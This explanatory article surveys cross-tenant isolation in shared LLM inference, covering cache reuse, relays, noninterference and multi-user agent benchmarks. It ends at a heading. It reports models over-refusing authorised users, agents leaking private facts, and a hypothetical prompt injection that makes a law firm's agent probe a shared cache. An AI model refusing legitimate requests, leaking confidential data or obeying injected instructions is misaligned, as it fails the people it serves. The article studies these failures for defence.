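# Isolation between principals in shared AI inference: how cross-tenant influence is defined and bounded

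## How one model serves many customers at once

Companies that sell access to AI models run them as shared services. A customer sends text to a large language model on the company's hardware, and the same copy of the model handles requests from many other customers at the same time. Using a trained model to produce replies is called inference, and sharing the model keeps the price of inference low. However, sharing also means that one customer's request can change how long another customer waits, what answer they receive or how much they are billed. Researchers who study isolation between principals try to determine which of these effects a service should permit, how to measure the others, and how to keep them below a stated bound.

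### Accounts and the people behind them

A principal is a person, organisation or system on whose behalf a request arrives and whose interests the service should respect. A tenant is a principal as the provider sees it, usually one paying account. The distinction matters because a provider tells customers apart only by account, and one account may hold many principals.

Relays, which buy access from model providers and resell it, are the clearest case of many customers sharing one account. According to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026), a relay authenticates each customer separately, meters their use and pays the provider's bill, but often forwards everyone's requests under one shared credential. The provider then sees a single tenant where there may be thousands of unrelated people. OpenRouter, one such relay, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens (words or word fragments)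 a month. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a shop's support assistant serves all the shop's customers through the shop's account, or when two teams in one law firm share an account while acting for competing clients.

A trust domain is a set of requests whose owners accept that they may learn about and affect each other. It may be a whole account, but it is often smaller. Sun and Xiao (2026) point out in *Where the Savings Go* that the boundaries that matter may be between a relay's end users, or between one customer's teams and sessions, and that only the layer that has information about such a boundary can draw it.

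Providers give that layer fairly coarse tools. OpenAI never shares its prompt caches (stores of reusable work on earlier prompts) between organisations, and it lets an application attach a separate key for each of its own customers or users. According to its *Prompt caching* documentation, Anthropic has separated caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, since February 2026, but it still separates them only by organisation for customers who use its models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex AI. Sun and colleagues note that an organisation can have at most 100 workspaces. A relay with more than 100 customers in one organisation therefore has to put some of them in the same workspace.

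### From request to first token

Suppose two unrelated customers, A and B, send prompts to the same service within a few milliseconds of each other. How the service handles them depends on its serving engine, the software that feeds requests to the model. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the code of vLLM, a widely used open-source engine.

Each prompt first reaches a gateway, which splits the text into tokens, and then a router, which picks one of several engines running copies of the model. vLLM's load balancer multiplies the number of requests waiting at each engine by four, adds the number running, and picks the engine with the lowest total. Besides load, OpenAI's routing uses a hash, or short fingerprint, of the prompt's opening tokens, so that prompts with the same beginning tend to reach a machine that has already processed that beginning.

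The request joins a queue on the chosen machine and then passes through two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the reply. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the chip can process them in parallel, and the speed of its arithmetic limits how fast this phase runs. In decode, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time, since each depends on those before it. For a single request, each decode pass reads all the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, to produce one token, so memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) puts this difference between the phases first among the features that make language models hard to serve.

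The engine interleaves the two phases in steps. In each step it selects a batch of work, runs the model once over the batch and releases the results. A token budget caps how many tokens one step may process. Sun and Xiao read the code and documentation of ten mainstream engines and found that all ten schedule in steps and, by default, admit waiting requests in order of arrival. Default budgets range from 768 tokens in DeepSpeed-FastGen to 16,384 in vLLM on cards with ample memory. Some engines, such as SGLang, keep prefill and decode in separate steps, while vLLM mixes them. It schedules requests already in decode first, then uses the rest of the budget for prefill.

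In this example, the budget is 2,048 tokens, vLLM's default on an Nvidia L40S card, and ten earlier requests are in decode. A's 3,000-token prompt arrives just before B's 500-token prompt.

| Step | Ten earlier requests | A | B | Tokens in the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2,038 | 0 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 10 | 962 | 500 | 1,472 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

A's prompt does not fit into the first step, so the engine processes part of it there and the rest in the second step, a technique called chunked prefill. B's prompt fits into the second step after the rest of A's. Both prefills end in step 2, so A and B receive their first tokens together. The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. B's time to first token depends on A here, because B's prefill would have finished in step 1 with no prompt ahead of it. On the L40S, a full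 step takes about 156 milliseconds with a model of 8 billion parameters.

At each step, the engine joins the sequences in the batch into one long sequence and uses masks to restrict each request's attention to its own tokens, so one request's text never enters another's context. The masks alone do not ensure batch invariance, the property that a request's output does not depend on which other requests are in the batch.

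### Why batching saves money

Most of the saving from batching comes during decode. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced vLLM, describes a model with 13 billion parameters whose weights fill about 65% of a 40 GB GPU, or 26 GB. To decode one token for one customer, the GPU reads all 26 GB. With 32 customers in the batch, it reads the same 26 GB once and produces 32 tokens, or about 0.8 GB per token. The GPU time per token keeps falling as the batch grows, until arithmetic becomes the limit. However, a larger batch makes each step longer, so each customer waits longer between tokens.

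Rebuilding the batch after every step made this practical for live traffic, because a finished request leaves at once and a new one can enter after waiting for a single step. If an engine batches whole requests instead, early arrivals wait for late ones, and short requests carry padding to match the length of long ones.

Memory then limits the batch size. On the 40 GB card, close to 30% of the memory, roughly 12 GB, remains for the running requests. One request to this older model can need up to 1.6 GB at its maximum length of 2,048 tokens, so only seven requests of that length fit at once.

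### The KV cache

That memory holds the KV cache, the stored keys and values that a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) computes for each token and keeps so that it need not recompute them. In each attention layer, every token i yields three vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to and including i, and its output is a weighted average of their values:

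oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) and j running from 1 to i,

where d is the length of the vectors and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. Later tokens never alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so an engine can compute them once and keep them. Earlier tokens do affect later entries, because each layer works on the output of the layer below, which has already mixed in the preceding text. The entry for the word "bank" thus differs between a prompt about rivers and a prompt about loans. An engine of this kind can reuse stored entries only for text that stands at the beginning of a prompt and matches from the very first token.

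The size of the cache follows from the model's dimensions. Each token needs one key and one value, for every layer and every key-value head (a head is one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer). For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, vectors of length 128 in each head and 16-bit values, which take 2 bytes each, the memory per token is

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes = 320 KiB.

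A single conversation of 131,072 tokens, a common maximum for models of this shape, needs 131,072 × 320 KiB = 40 GiB, more than half of an 80 GB card. The design already reduces memory use by having several query heads share each key-value head. With 64 key-value heads instead of 8, the same conversation would take 320 GiB.

Before vLLM, engines reserved one contiguous stretch of memory for each request, long enough for the longest reply it might receive. Kwon and colleagues found that 20.4% to 38.2% of the reserved memory in those systems held actual token data. Their remedy, PagedAttention, borrows from how operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into blocks of a fixed number of tokens, 16 by default in vLLM, and assigns them wherever there is room as a request grows. A 16-token block takes 5 MiB in the 80-layer model. With PagedAttention, throughput rose by a factor of two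 to four at the same latency.

### Finding a block that already exists

Fixed-size blocks also make it easy to share work between requests. Many prompts begin alike, with the same instructions, tool descriptions or reference document, and prefix reuse means that an engine computes such a beginning once. It then needs a quick way to recognise the beginning when it comes back. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the usual method as a chain of hashes. For blocks of B tokens and a hash function H,

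h₀ = H(tokens 0 to B−1),

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens jB to (j+1)B−1) for every later block j.

The engine stores block j under the resulting key hⱼ. Each key depends on the one before it, so two blocks share a key only if their tokens and all the preceding text match (barring a collision, which a good hash function makes negligibly rare). When a request arrives, the engine computes the keys for its prompt and looks them up in order, starting from the first, until one is missing. It reuses the blocks it finds and computes the rest.

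Suppose A and B both build a travel assistant from the same public template, changing one word. To keep the example short, assume a block holds four tokens and each word or punctuation mark is one token.

| Block | A's prompt | B's prompt | Same key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | You answer questions for | You answer questions for | Yes |
| 1 | a travel company . | a travel company . | Yes |
| 2 | Be brief and polite | Be brief and formal | No |
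| 3 | . Where is Oslo | . Where is Oslo | No |
| 4 | ? | ? | None |

The first 11 tokens agree, but only eight can be reused because block 2 differs in its last token. Block 3 contains the same tokens in both prompts but doesn't match, because its cache key includes the cache key of block 2. The attention keys and values stored for block 3 would be wrong for the other prompt anyway. Block 4 has no cache key because it isn't full, and vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* documentation specifies that the engine caches only full blocks.

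Other designs match more finely or more loosely. SGLang keeps prefixes in a tree and can match them token by token. Some applications store whole replies and return one when a new question is identical or similar to an old one. Prefix reuse shortens prefill but not decode, because the model still has to generate a new reply.

When a request ends, vLLM puts its blocks in a queue of free memory but leaves their contents and keys in place, so a later request with the same beginning can still reuse them. If memory runs short, the engine overwrites the blocks at the head of the queue, which have gone unused the longest. One customer's long prompt can therefore cause another customer's saved blocks to be overwritten.

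The formula doesn't include the account, so unless the engine adds something to it, B's request will reuse A's blocks as readily as B's own. A cross-tenant hit is the reuse of keys and values that another account's request produced. To prevent such hits, a provider can add a value called a salt to the first block's cache key, so that only requests with the same salt can reuse the blocks.

Providers have a strong incentive to reuse cached prefixes because it saves time and memory. Addagada found that caching a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens cut the time to first token from 149.6 milliseconds to 32.8 for a model of 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 card. In the scheduling example above, if 2,000 of A's 3,000 tokens were cached, only 1,000 would remain to compute and A would finish in the first step. In the 80-layer model, a prefix of 2,000 tokens takes 625 MiB, and a hundred simultaneous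 requests can all read one copy, whereas separate copies would take 61 GiB.

Providers pass part of the saving on to customers. On most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write a prefix to the cache and 0.1 times to read it. If ten requests share a prefix, that prefix costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, instead of 10 times. On a few of the newest models, a read costs 0.05 times the normal price, which lowers the total to 1.70 times.

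### What customers share

Two customers on the same machine may have these things in common:

- the weights, which both only read;
- the KV cache, where one customer's blocks take up space another could use and, if the keys allow it, serve another's prompt;
- the batch, which runs both customers' tokens through the model in one pass;
- the queue, in which a long prompt delays whatever stands behind it;
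- the chip, with its arithmetic units, memory bandwidth and power supply;
- agent memory, where it exists: notes that an AI agent saves in one session and reads in another.

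## Why designs that assume a single principal fail

Two customers can share a cache, a relay's account or a conversation with the same model without any reason to trust each other. Many designs nevertheless treat everyone who can reach a component as a single principal. This is safe if they all share one trust domain, or if one authority can settle conflicts between them. A model on a laptop that only its owner uses meets both conditions. A company's assistant may serve departments that keep secrets from each other, but a director can still settle their disputes. Strangers who use the same cloud service meet neither.

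A cache must account for which users share a trust domain, because reusing cached data can reveal what someone else sent. An assistant that takes instructions from several people must also account for each person's authority, because their instructions may conflict. Cache keys, accounts and training data each leave out information that a service needs to tell principals apart.

### Cache keys leave out the sender

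Besides the text, a cache key can include what the vLLM documentation calls extra hashes, because two prompts with identical tokens can still need different attention keys and values. An image, for example, becomes a run of identical placeholder tokens, so the engine adds a hash of the image itself. It also adds the identity of any LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises the model. The cache key covers whatever could make a stored block wrong for a later prompt. It doesn't include the sender, because who sent a prompt doesn't affect the stored values.

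Addagada found the same omission in SGLang and in LMCache, a cache layer that works alongside such engines. The omission is harmless for a single user or a team that shares everything. Between strangers, however, one customer can infer from a fast reply that somebody else has recently sent the same text.

A salt supplies the missing information only if somebody sets it, and in vLLM it is an optional field of each request. The documentation describes users or requests that share a salt as a trust group. A gateway that has authenticated the sender needs to choose the salt, because customers who chose their own might copy someone else's.

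A cache of stored data can fail more seriously than a cache of attention keys and values. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that came to involve people other than their main user. In one case, an operator put an application designed for one local user on a shared cloud server. The application used a Redis cache (Redis is a common in-memory data store) that did not distinguish between users. That would not have mattered on a personal computer with one user, but on the server two people ran the application in separate sessions that both used the cache.

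### When an account holds more than one trust domain

Providers now mostly restrict cache reuse to one account, and so treat the account as the trust domain. That is sound only if everyone whose requests pass through an account accepts that the others may learn about them.

Sun and Xiao (2026) argue in *Isonomy* against treating an account as a single principal. They apply the principle of least privilege, which holds that a credential should grant only the access its purpose requires. An API key, the secret string that identifies an account in each request, lets its holder send requests and charge them to the account. Neither purpose requires learning anything about other requests made with the same key. Sun and Xiao base their case on three ways an account can come to include people who do not trust each other.

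**Resellers pool their users under shared credentials.** *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports tests from late 2025 that compared direct access to OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks with access through OpenRouter. In each test across accounts, one account sent a random prompt of 4,096 tokens and another sent a prompt with the same first 3,891 tokens. With direct access, neither response times nor the providers' counts of cached tokens gave any sign of reuse between accounts. Through OpenRouter's shared credentials, all three providers reused one customer's prefix for another. Groq's counts showed a cache hit every time and OpenAI's showed one in 4.8% of requests, while Fireworks replied faster, in 0.386 seconds on average instead of 0.428. The reuse stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys through OpenRouter, which suggests that the shared credentials caused it.

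The problem extends beyond OpenRouter. Sun and colleagues ran five open-source gateways, which are programs for operating a relay, and none chose the provider credential by customer by default. Three chose a credential separately for each request, so an operator who adds credentials spreads each customer's prompts over more shared caches. On OpenRouter, they took 28 popular model labels from one week's rankings in the summer of 2026. Twelve showed reuse across accounts, one did not, 11 gave unclear results, and four went untested.

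The relay can identify which customer sent each request, but that information can be lost at any step on the way to the provider. In the Sub2API gateway, the adapter for xAI's Grok models gave each customer a separate cache namespace, but the general adapter for OpenAI's format passed on a value that customers shared, so their caches mixed.

Even a careful relay may not have enough workspaces to separate all its users. Sun and colleagues reported a limit of 100 workspaces, which is now out of date. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces* documentation, the default is 1,000 per organisation, and customers can ask for more. If OpenRouter divided its 10 million users evenly among 1,000 workspaces, each would still hold 10,000 people.

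Sun and Xiao concede that if one person writes every request and alone reads the replies, it matters little what else the key reveals. Neither condition holds for an agent, which sends requests that nobody reviews and can pass on what it learns through the network or the file system. It may also follow instructions that outsiders have hidden in text it reads, an attack called prompt injection.

Suppose a law firm's agent reads an email from the opposing side, and hidden instructions in the email make it check whether a certain document is in the firm's cache. The requests carry the firm's own key, although the opponent is their real author. The provider knows from the key who pays, but has no information about who caused the agent to write the requests. Sun and Xiao present this as a threat to design against and do not report a case of it.

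A provider can check that a key is valid, but can't tell from this whether the person using it is its rightful owner. If the whole account shares a cache, someone with a stolen key may learn about the owner's prompts as well as run up charges.

Sun and Xiao would therefore reverse the default, so that each request stands alone unless it names a group with which it may share.

The main defence of an account boundary is that it is simple and enforceable. The provider already has to authenticate the API key to bill the customer. On Anthropic's platform, every request other than organisation-level administration runs in exactly one workspace, and the same boundary applies to files, batches, spending limits and rate limits. An administrator can give each team a workspace and see who belongs to it.

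Providers often make weaker promises about finer boundaries. At one provider, Sun and colleagues compared separate accounts with separate values in a namespace field. Each prevented reuse in all five trials, but the provider did not document the field as access control. Customers who rely on it therefore have no promise that it will keep preventing reuse.

Narrower sharing also reduces throughput. Sun and Xiao tested two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model at full load. Isolation by account kept 94.5% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing when most reuse occurred within accounts, and 80.2% when more came from documents common to several accounts. Refusing all reuse between requests would eliminate the saving entirely.

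The account is therefore a reasonable trust domain for a developer working alone, or for a team whose members already read each other's documents, as long as they control their keys and what their agents read. It is a poor trust domain when the account holder serves people who do not know each other and whom the provider cannot tell apart.

### Models trained to satisfy one user

When several people use an assistant in the same conversation, the model itself has to tell them apart. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that current training does not prepare it for this. Chat data normally has a single user role, so an application with several users merges their messages into one and includes their names as ordinary text. Fine-tuning then teaches the model one distribution of replies to the merged text. Developers usually then train a reward model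 on people's choices between pairs of replies. The reward model gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), which has no term for whose interests the reply serves, so a reply that pleases an engineer but harms the finance director still gets a single score.

Yang and colleagues replace the single score with a decision problem for N users. Each user i has a utility Uᵢ, an authority level pᵢ and a private context Cᵢ, which holds that user's background, preferences and sensitive information. The agent should choose the action a that solves

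maximise Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C_share, Π).

The nonnegative weights wᵢ set how much each user's utility counts. F is the set of actions that an explicit policy Π permits, given the shared context C_share. The policy's precedence rules prevent the agent from serving a lower-ranking user at the expense of a higher-ranking user's conflicting request. Its access rules let the agent reveal information from Cᵢ only to people the policy authorises.

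Weights alone would not protect a secret. Suppose an engineer would gain 5 units of utility from learning a salary figure, and the HR director would lose 1 unit if it were disclosed. With equal weights, disclosure scores 5 − 1 = 4 and silence scores 0, so maximising the sum means disclosing the figure. An access rule removes disclosure from F regardless of the sum. Ordinary training covers the case of a single user, where the sum has one term and there is nobody to keep secrets from.

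Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, fixes the weights and the policy in advance and measures whether models comply. It contains three tests:

- **Instruction following.** Two to ten users of different rank give instructions that may conflict. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks for help continuing it. One set of 304 scenarios measures which instructions the model accepts, and another set of 1,298 measures whether its replies satisfy checkable requirements such as a word limit. The selection score is F₁ = 2|A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|), where A is the set of instructions the model accepts and V the set it should accept. A model that accepts all three valid instructions and one invalid one scores 6/7, or 86%.
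- **Access control.** In 216 scenarios, the model guards a resource such as a salary database and has a list of authorised users. Others try to obtain the contents, in some versions by claiming false authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users to whom the model discloses nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for.
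- **Meeting coordination.** In another 216 scenarios, the model has to find a time that suits every required participant. The users state their availability at the start in half of the scenarios, and in the other half the model has to ask.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, from Llama 3 8B to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now have newer models, so the scores are not a measure of the best current systems. Six of the 26 scored as follows, in per cent:

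| Model | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

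A model can get a high privacy score by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed almost nothing to unauthorised users, but it also failed about 40% of authorised ones. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so protecting privacy and serving authorised users are largely compatible. Some models did worse in long conversations, such as Claude Sonnet 5, whose privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth.

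These scores alone do not show that having several principals causes the difficulty, so Yang and colleagues reran the access and meeting tests on four older models with only one person speaking. In the meeting test, a single organiser with access to everyone's calendar replaced the participants. Success rose by 15 to 32 points for every model, and for GPT-5.2 it rose from 63.0% to 94.4% when all availability was known at the start. This is good evidence that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty in that test, although the absolute scores also depend on which model plays the users.

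On access control, the presence of other principals changed what Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 disclosed, in opposite directions. Removing the other speakers raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score from 78.3% to 89.6% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 100% to 68.1%.

Better labels may not be enough. Yang and colleagues tried three formats for labelling every message with its sender, and the choice made little difference in the access test. They also gave the four older models a register of identities and ranks, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy in carrying out instructions by 7.3 points, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8 and had no clear effect on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o-mini. The models evidently need both identity information and a reliable way to act on it. For confidential data, Yang and colleagues recommend authorisation checks outside the model.

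A model that serves whoever is speaking can also fail a single principal. For example, an agent selling a car for its owner should not tell the buyer the lowest price the owner would accept. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on such cases. Nine failed their principal in at most 19.5% of runs, three failed in at least 53.6%, and one fell in between. The three with the highest failure rates mostly failed by refusing the principal's own legitimate requests. Li and Shi tried both further training and a prompt with rules about loyalty, but found that reducing leaks increased refusals, and vice versa.

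### Keeping principals apart and serving them jointly

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) calls a session multi-principal if two or more independent principals each have at least one agent in it and no principal has authority over the others' agents. In its example, two engineers, Alice and Bob, each have a coding agent working in the same repository. Alice's agent sets out to fix a bug in two authentication files while Bob's agent reorganises those files and a third. The two main agent protocols do not cover this case. The Model Context Protocol standardises how an agent calls tools, and Agent-to-Agent standardises how one agent delegates work to others under a single owner.

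According to Qian and colleagues, such a session has neither a shared trust domain nor a common decision-maker. Because trust isn't shared, each principal needs protection from what the others could learn or alter. The lack of a common decision-maker also means that nobody has the authority to set the weights wᵢ in Yang and colleagues' formula, and a conflict has no agreed solution.

A provider can work on keeping principals apart without knowing what any of them wants. It needs to know which principal each request belongs to and prevent that request from affecting other principals in ways its policy does not allow. But separation will not help Alice and Bob if their agents have to produce one version of a file. They need an agreement, a rule fixed in advance or an arbiter whom both accept. In Qian and colleagues' protocol for such cases, agents announce their planned changes, a coordinator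 reports overlaps, and disputes can go to a person with agreed authority.

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues covers both problems. Its access-control test deals with keeping principals apart, and its tests of conflicting instructions and meetings deal with serving them jointly.

Two customers who buy inference from the same provider usually do not share a task. If A and B each run a travel assistant, neither needs the other's consent, and their interests conflict mainly when capacity runs short and the provider must decide who waits. Isolation in shared inference therefore mostly means keeping principals apart, and it does not require a theory of whose wishes should prevail.

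## What counts as contamination between principals

A provider that wants to keep two customers apart needs a test for whether one has affected the other. Researchers developed the main ideas in the 1970s and 1980s for multi-user computers, and those ideas apply to shared inference with some changes.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. An operating system can stop the service from reading the customer's other files, but it is harder to stop the service from passing data it is allowed to read to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem and listed ways they might happen. The service might write the data to a file that its owner can read, or encode it in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. It might also vary its computation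 and disk use so that another program can decode a message from changes in the machine's speed.

Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the effect on system load. Covert channels are not intended for communication and may be slow and noisy, but a suitable code can send information through them reliably as long as the effect on performance is not zero.

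Lampson rejected the simplest solution, total isolation, as impractical. Under that rule a confined program calls no other program, but even reading a file or waiting for a turn on the processor involves the operating system. He proposed instead that the customer decide in advance what the service may put into each channel. For example, the customer could work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system could slow the service down until its load matched the customer's specification.

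Shared inference has similar channels in its caches, bills and queues. Lampson's service leaks on purpose, whereas customer A of a model provider rarely wants to signal to customer B. A's requests can still change B's bill and waiting time, so a definition of contamination can't depend on anyone's intentions.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied such a definition. They model a system as a machine that moves from state to state as users issue commands, with an output function that determines what each user sees in each state. Let w be a sequence of commands from all users, and let w∖A be the same sequence with A's commands deleted. A is noninterfering with B if

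out_B(w) = out_B(w∖A) for every sequence w,

where out_B is what B sees at the end.

In the earlier example of two travel assistants, if A goes first and the cache keys are unsalted, B's usage record shows eight cached tokens. Without A's request, it shows none. This one sequence proves that A interferes with B. Proving that A does not interfere is much harder, because what B observes must be the same with and without A's requests in every possible sequence.

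The definition covers only what the output function returns, though it does not require a list of channels. If the function returns only reply text, a system can satisfy the definition and still leak through timing. For shared inference, the function should return B's whole view, meaning everything B can observe of its own requests. Sun and Xiao include in this view the time, content and usage fields of each piece of output, as well as status codes, headers and billing records.

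Noninterference is also one-way, so B can interfere with A even if A does not interfere with B. Goguen and Meseguer call a group isolated only if it does not interfere with anyone outside it and nobody outside interferes with it. Two unrelated customers need isolation in this sense.

### When outputs are random

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so B may get two different answers to the same prompt even if A does nothing. For such a system, the comparison has to be between probability distributions. Write V_B(x) for B's view when A's input is x. Probabilistic noninterference requires that, for any two inputs x and x′ under comparison,

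Pr[V_B(x) ∈ E] = Pr[V_B(x′) ∈ E] for every event E.

A weaker rule would require only that the same views remain possible. Suppose B's reply arrives within 50 milliseconds in 90% of cases if A has sent a certain text, and in 10% if A has not. Fast and slow replies are possible either way, so the weaker rule is satisfied, but a fast reply still gives B considerable evidence that A sent the text. Gray and Syverson (1998), in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, point out that a system can satisfy many of the earlier definitions of security and still contain channels of this kind.

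The distributions must also match for B's requests taken together. Suppose B sends two requests, each equally likely to be fast or slow. Without A, the two speeds are independent, but with A, they are always the same. B can learn about A only by comparing the two speeds. For the same reason, Sun and Xiao pool the records of all accounts an observer controls.

A single run cannot show a violation, since a surprising answer may be an unlikely draw from an unchanged distribution. If the server is deterministic, two runs are enough to show one. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran an agent twice on 400 security test cases and changed only the hash seed, a Python interpreter setting unrelated to the task. The outcome changed in 59 cases. Repeating either run with its own seed gave the same 400 outcomes, so the seed must have caused the difference.

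On a server with random outputs, even comparing pairs of runs can mislead. Bounite and Iklassov give the example of a test that succeeds with probability 0.5 in one condition and 0.6 in another. A run from each condition will disagree with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Two runs from the first condition also disagree half the time, so counting disagreements would not detect the difference between the conditions. Comparing success rates over many runs would detect it.

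### Leaks and corruption

Noninterference is defined the same way whichever party is hostile. If A's input changes B's view, a curious B can learn something about A, which breaches confidentiality, and a malicious or careless A has altered what B receives, which breaches integrity.

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, show that the two have the same mathematical form. They write I(X; Y | Z) for the information that X and Y give about each other once Z is known, and define

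leakage = I(secret inputs; public outputs | public inputs),

contamination = I(untrusted inputs; trusted outputs | trusted inputs).

Between two customers, A's leakage to B and A's influence on B are both measured by I(A's input; B's view | B's input), the information that B's view carries about A's input once B's own input is known. Suppose a program takes one bit from each customer and shows B a 1 if the bits differ and a 0 if they match. B knows its own bit, so it can work out A's bit exactly from the result. A can also flip B's result by changing its own bit.

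Clarkson and Schneider use "contamination" only for integrity. They count a contaminant whenever it is present, even if the user could easily filter it out. An output can also be wrong without containing a contaminant. If random noise garbles B's result, B has lost information, but no other party's input has reached B. They call this loss "suppression", and it has no counterpart in confidentiality. A model's own random mistake is suppression, because no other principal caused it.

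### What a sharing policy permits

If nobody could influence anybody else, a team could not keep shared notes and customers could not share a queue. Goguen and Meseguer therefore separate the system from its security policy, which is a set of noninterference assertions. They want the policy to reflect its users' needs, since organisations differ in what they have to protect. A policy can permit influence only through one named channel, or make permission depend on earlier events, such as one user granting access to another.

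Influence is any change in the distribution of B's view that A's requests cause, and contamination is influence that the policy does not permit. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, show how to build the permission into the definition. A function L picks out the facts about an input that the policy allows to have an effect. Their version limits the change in the probability of a forbidden output. Applied to B's whole view, with no change tolerated, the condition becomes

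if L(x) = L(x′), then V_B(x) and V_B(x′) have the same distribution.

For example, a provider might let L(x) consist of the arrival times and lengths of A's requests. B's waiting time may then depend on the length of A's prompt but not on its wording. If L(x) is the entire input, A's input may affect B in any way. If L is the same for all inputs, including no request at all, B must not be able to tell whether A has sent any requests.

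### Choosing the comparison

The policy determines which pairs of worlds to compare, and a poor choice of pairs gives wrong verdicts. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, called the proper treatment of causal factors in such models "very tricky".

Goguen and Meseguer remove all of A's commands, so any effect of A's activity on B counts as interference. In the earlier scheduling example, removing A's long prompt gives B its first token one step sooner, so A has interfered even if the two never share a cache entry.

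Sun and Xiao keep A's request but replace its text with fresh text of the same length that nobody else has used. This comparison treats A's presence, the size of its prompts and the resulting load as harmless. In the scheduling example, B waits equally long with either text, so the comparison shows no influence.

The replacement has to cover every occurrence of the text. Suppose A's own cache holds the first 2,000 tokens of A's prompt from an earlier request, so both customers get their first token in the first step. Replacing the text only in the later request would break the cache match and delay B by a step, even though no data had crossed between accounts. Using the same new text in both requests preserves the match.

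Sun and Xiao also assume that A's replies have fixed lengths and that the timing and size of A's later requests don't depend on what the replies contain. Otherwise, changing the text could change A's load, and B could notice the change in load even with separate caches.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, study agents that keep notes or conversation history for several users. They run a later user's task twice, once with the shared state unchanged and once after adding a single past interaction. In their example, a user asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition, so when a colleague who means the calendar year asks the same question, it answers 2 instead of 0.

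Under this definition, a change counts as contamination only if the added interaction caused it and it harms the later user's task. This excludes helpful reuse and leaks that leave the later user's answer correct, so the definition tests for integrity, not confidentiality. Lampson thought that customers who got incorrect results at least had evidence for a complaint, but the colleague in this example sees only a plausible number.

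The table shows which events each comparison would count against a service, before any policy excuses them.

| Event | Remove A's request | Replace A's text | Add A's past interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B waits behind A's long prompt | Yes | No | No |
| B's request reuses A's cached prefix | Yes | Yes | Only if it harms B's task |
| A's note helps B's agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| A's meaning of "last year" gives B a wrong count | Yes | Yes | Yes |

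A comparison can also change too much. He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Indistinguishable Agents*, consider an agent that shops for a user while the merchant watches. The merchant needs the user's shoe size but has no need to know about an illness. They compare twin worlds that differ only in private facts the task does not require. If S is the private fact, C the information the task needs and V the merchant's view, then

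I(S; V) = I(S; C) + I(S; V | C)

whenever the task forces the agent to reveal C. The first term is unavoidable. An order for a wheelchair suggests a disability, for example, however discreet the agent is. Only the second term measures what a better agent could have kept private.

In tests with Qwen3-8B as the shopping agent, another model tried to distinguish the twin worlds using the merchant's view. Its advantage was 0.56 on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. In episodes where a judge model found no disclosure, the advantage was still 0.23 to 0.29, depending on the agent's prompt. In one such episode, the agent told the shop that the customer "is going through a personal transition" after the user had described a spouse's gender transition. Comparing the worlds detected influence that a search for named secrets missed.

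### Hard cases

#### A cache hit on a public prompt

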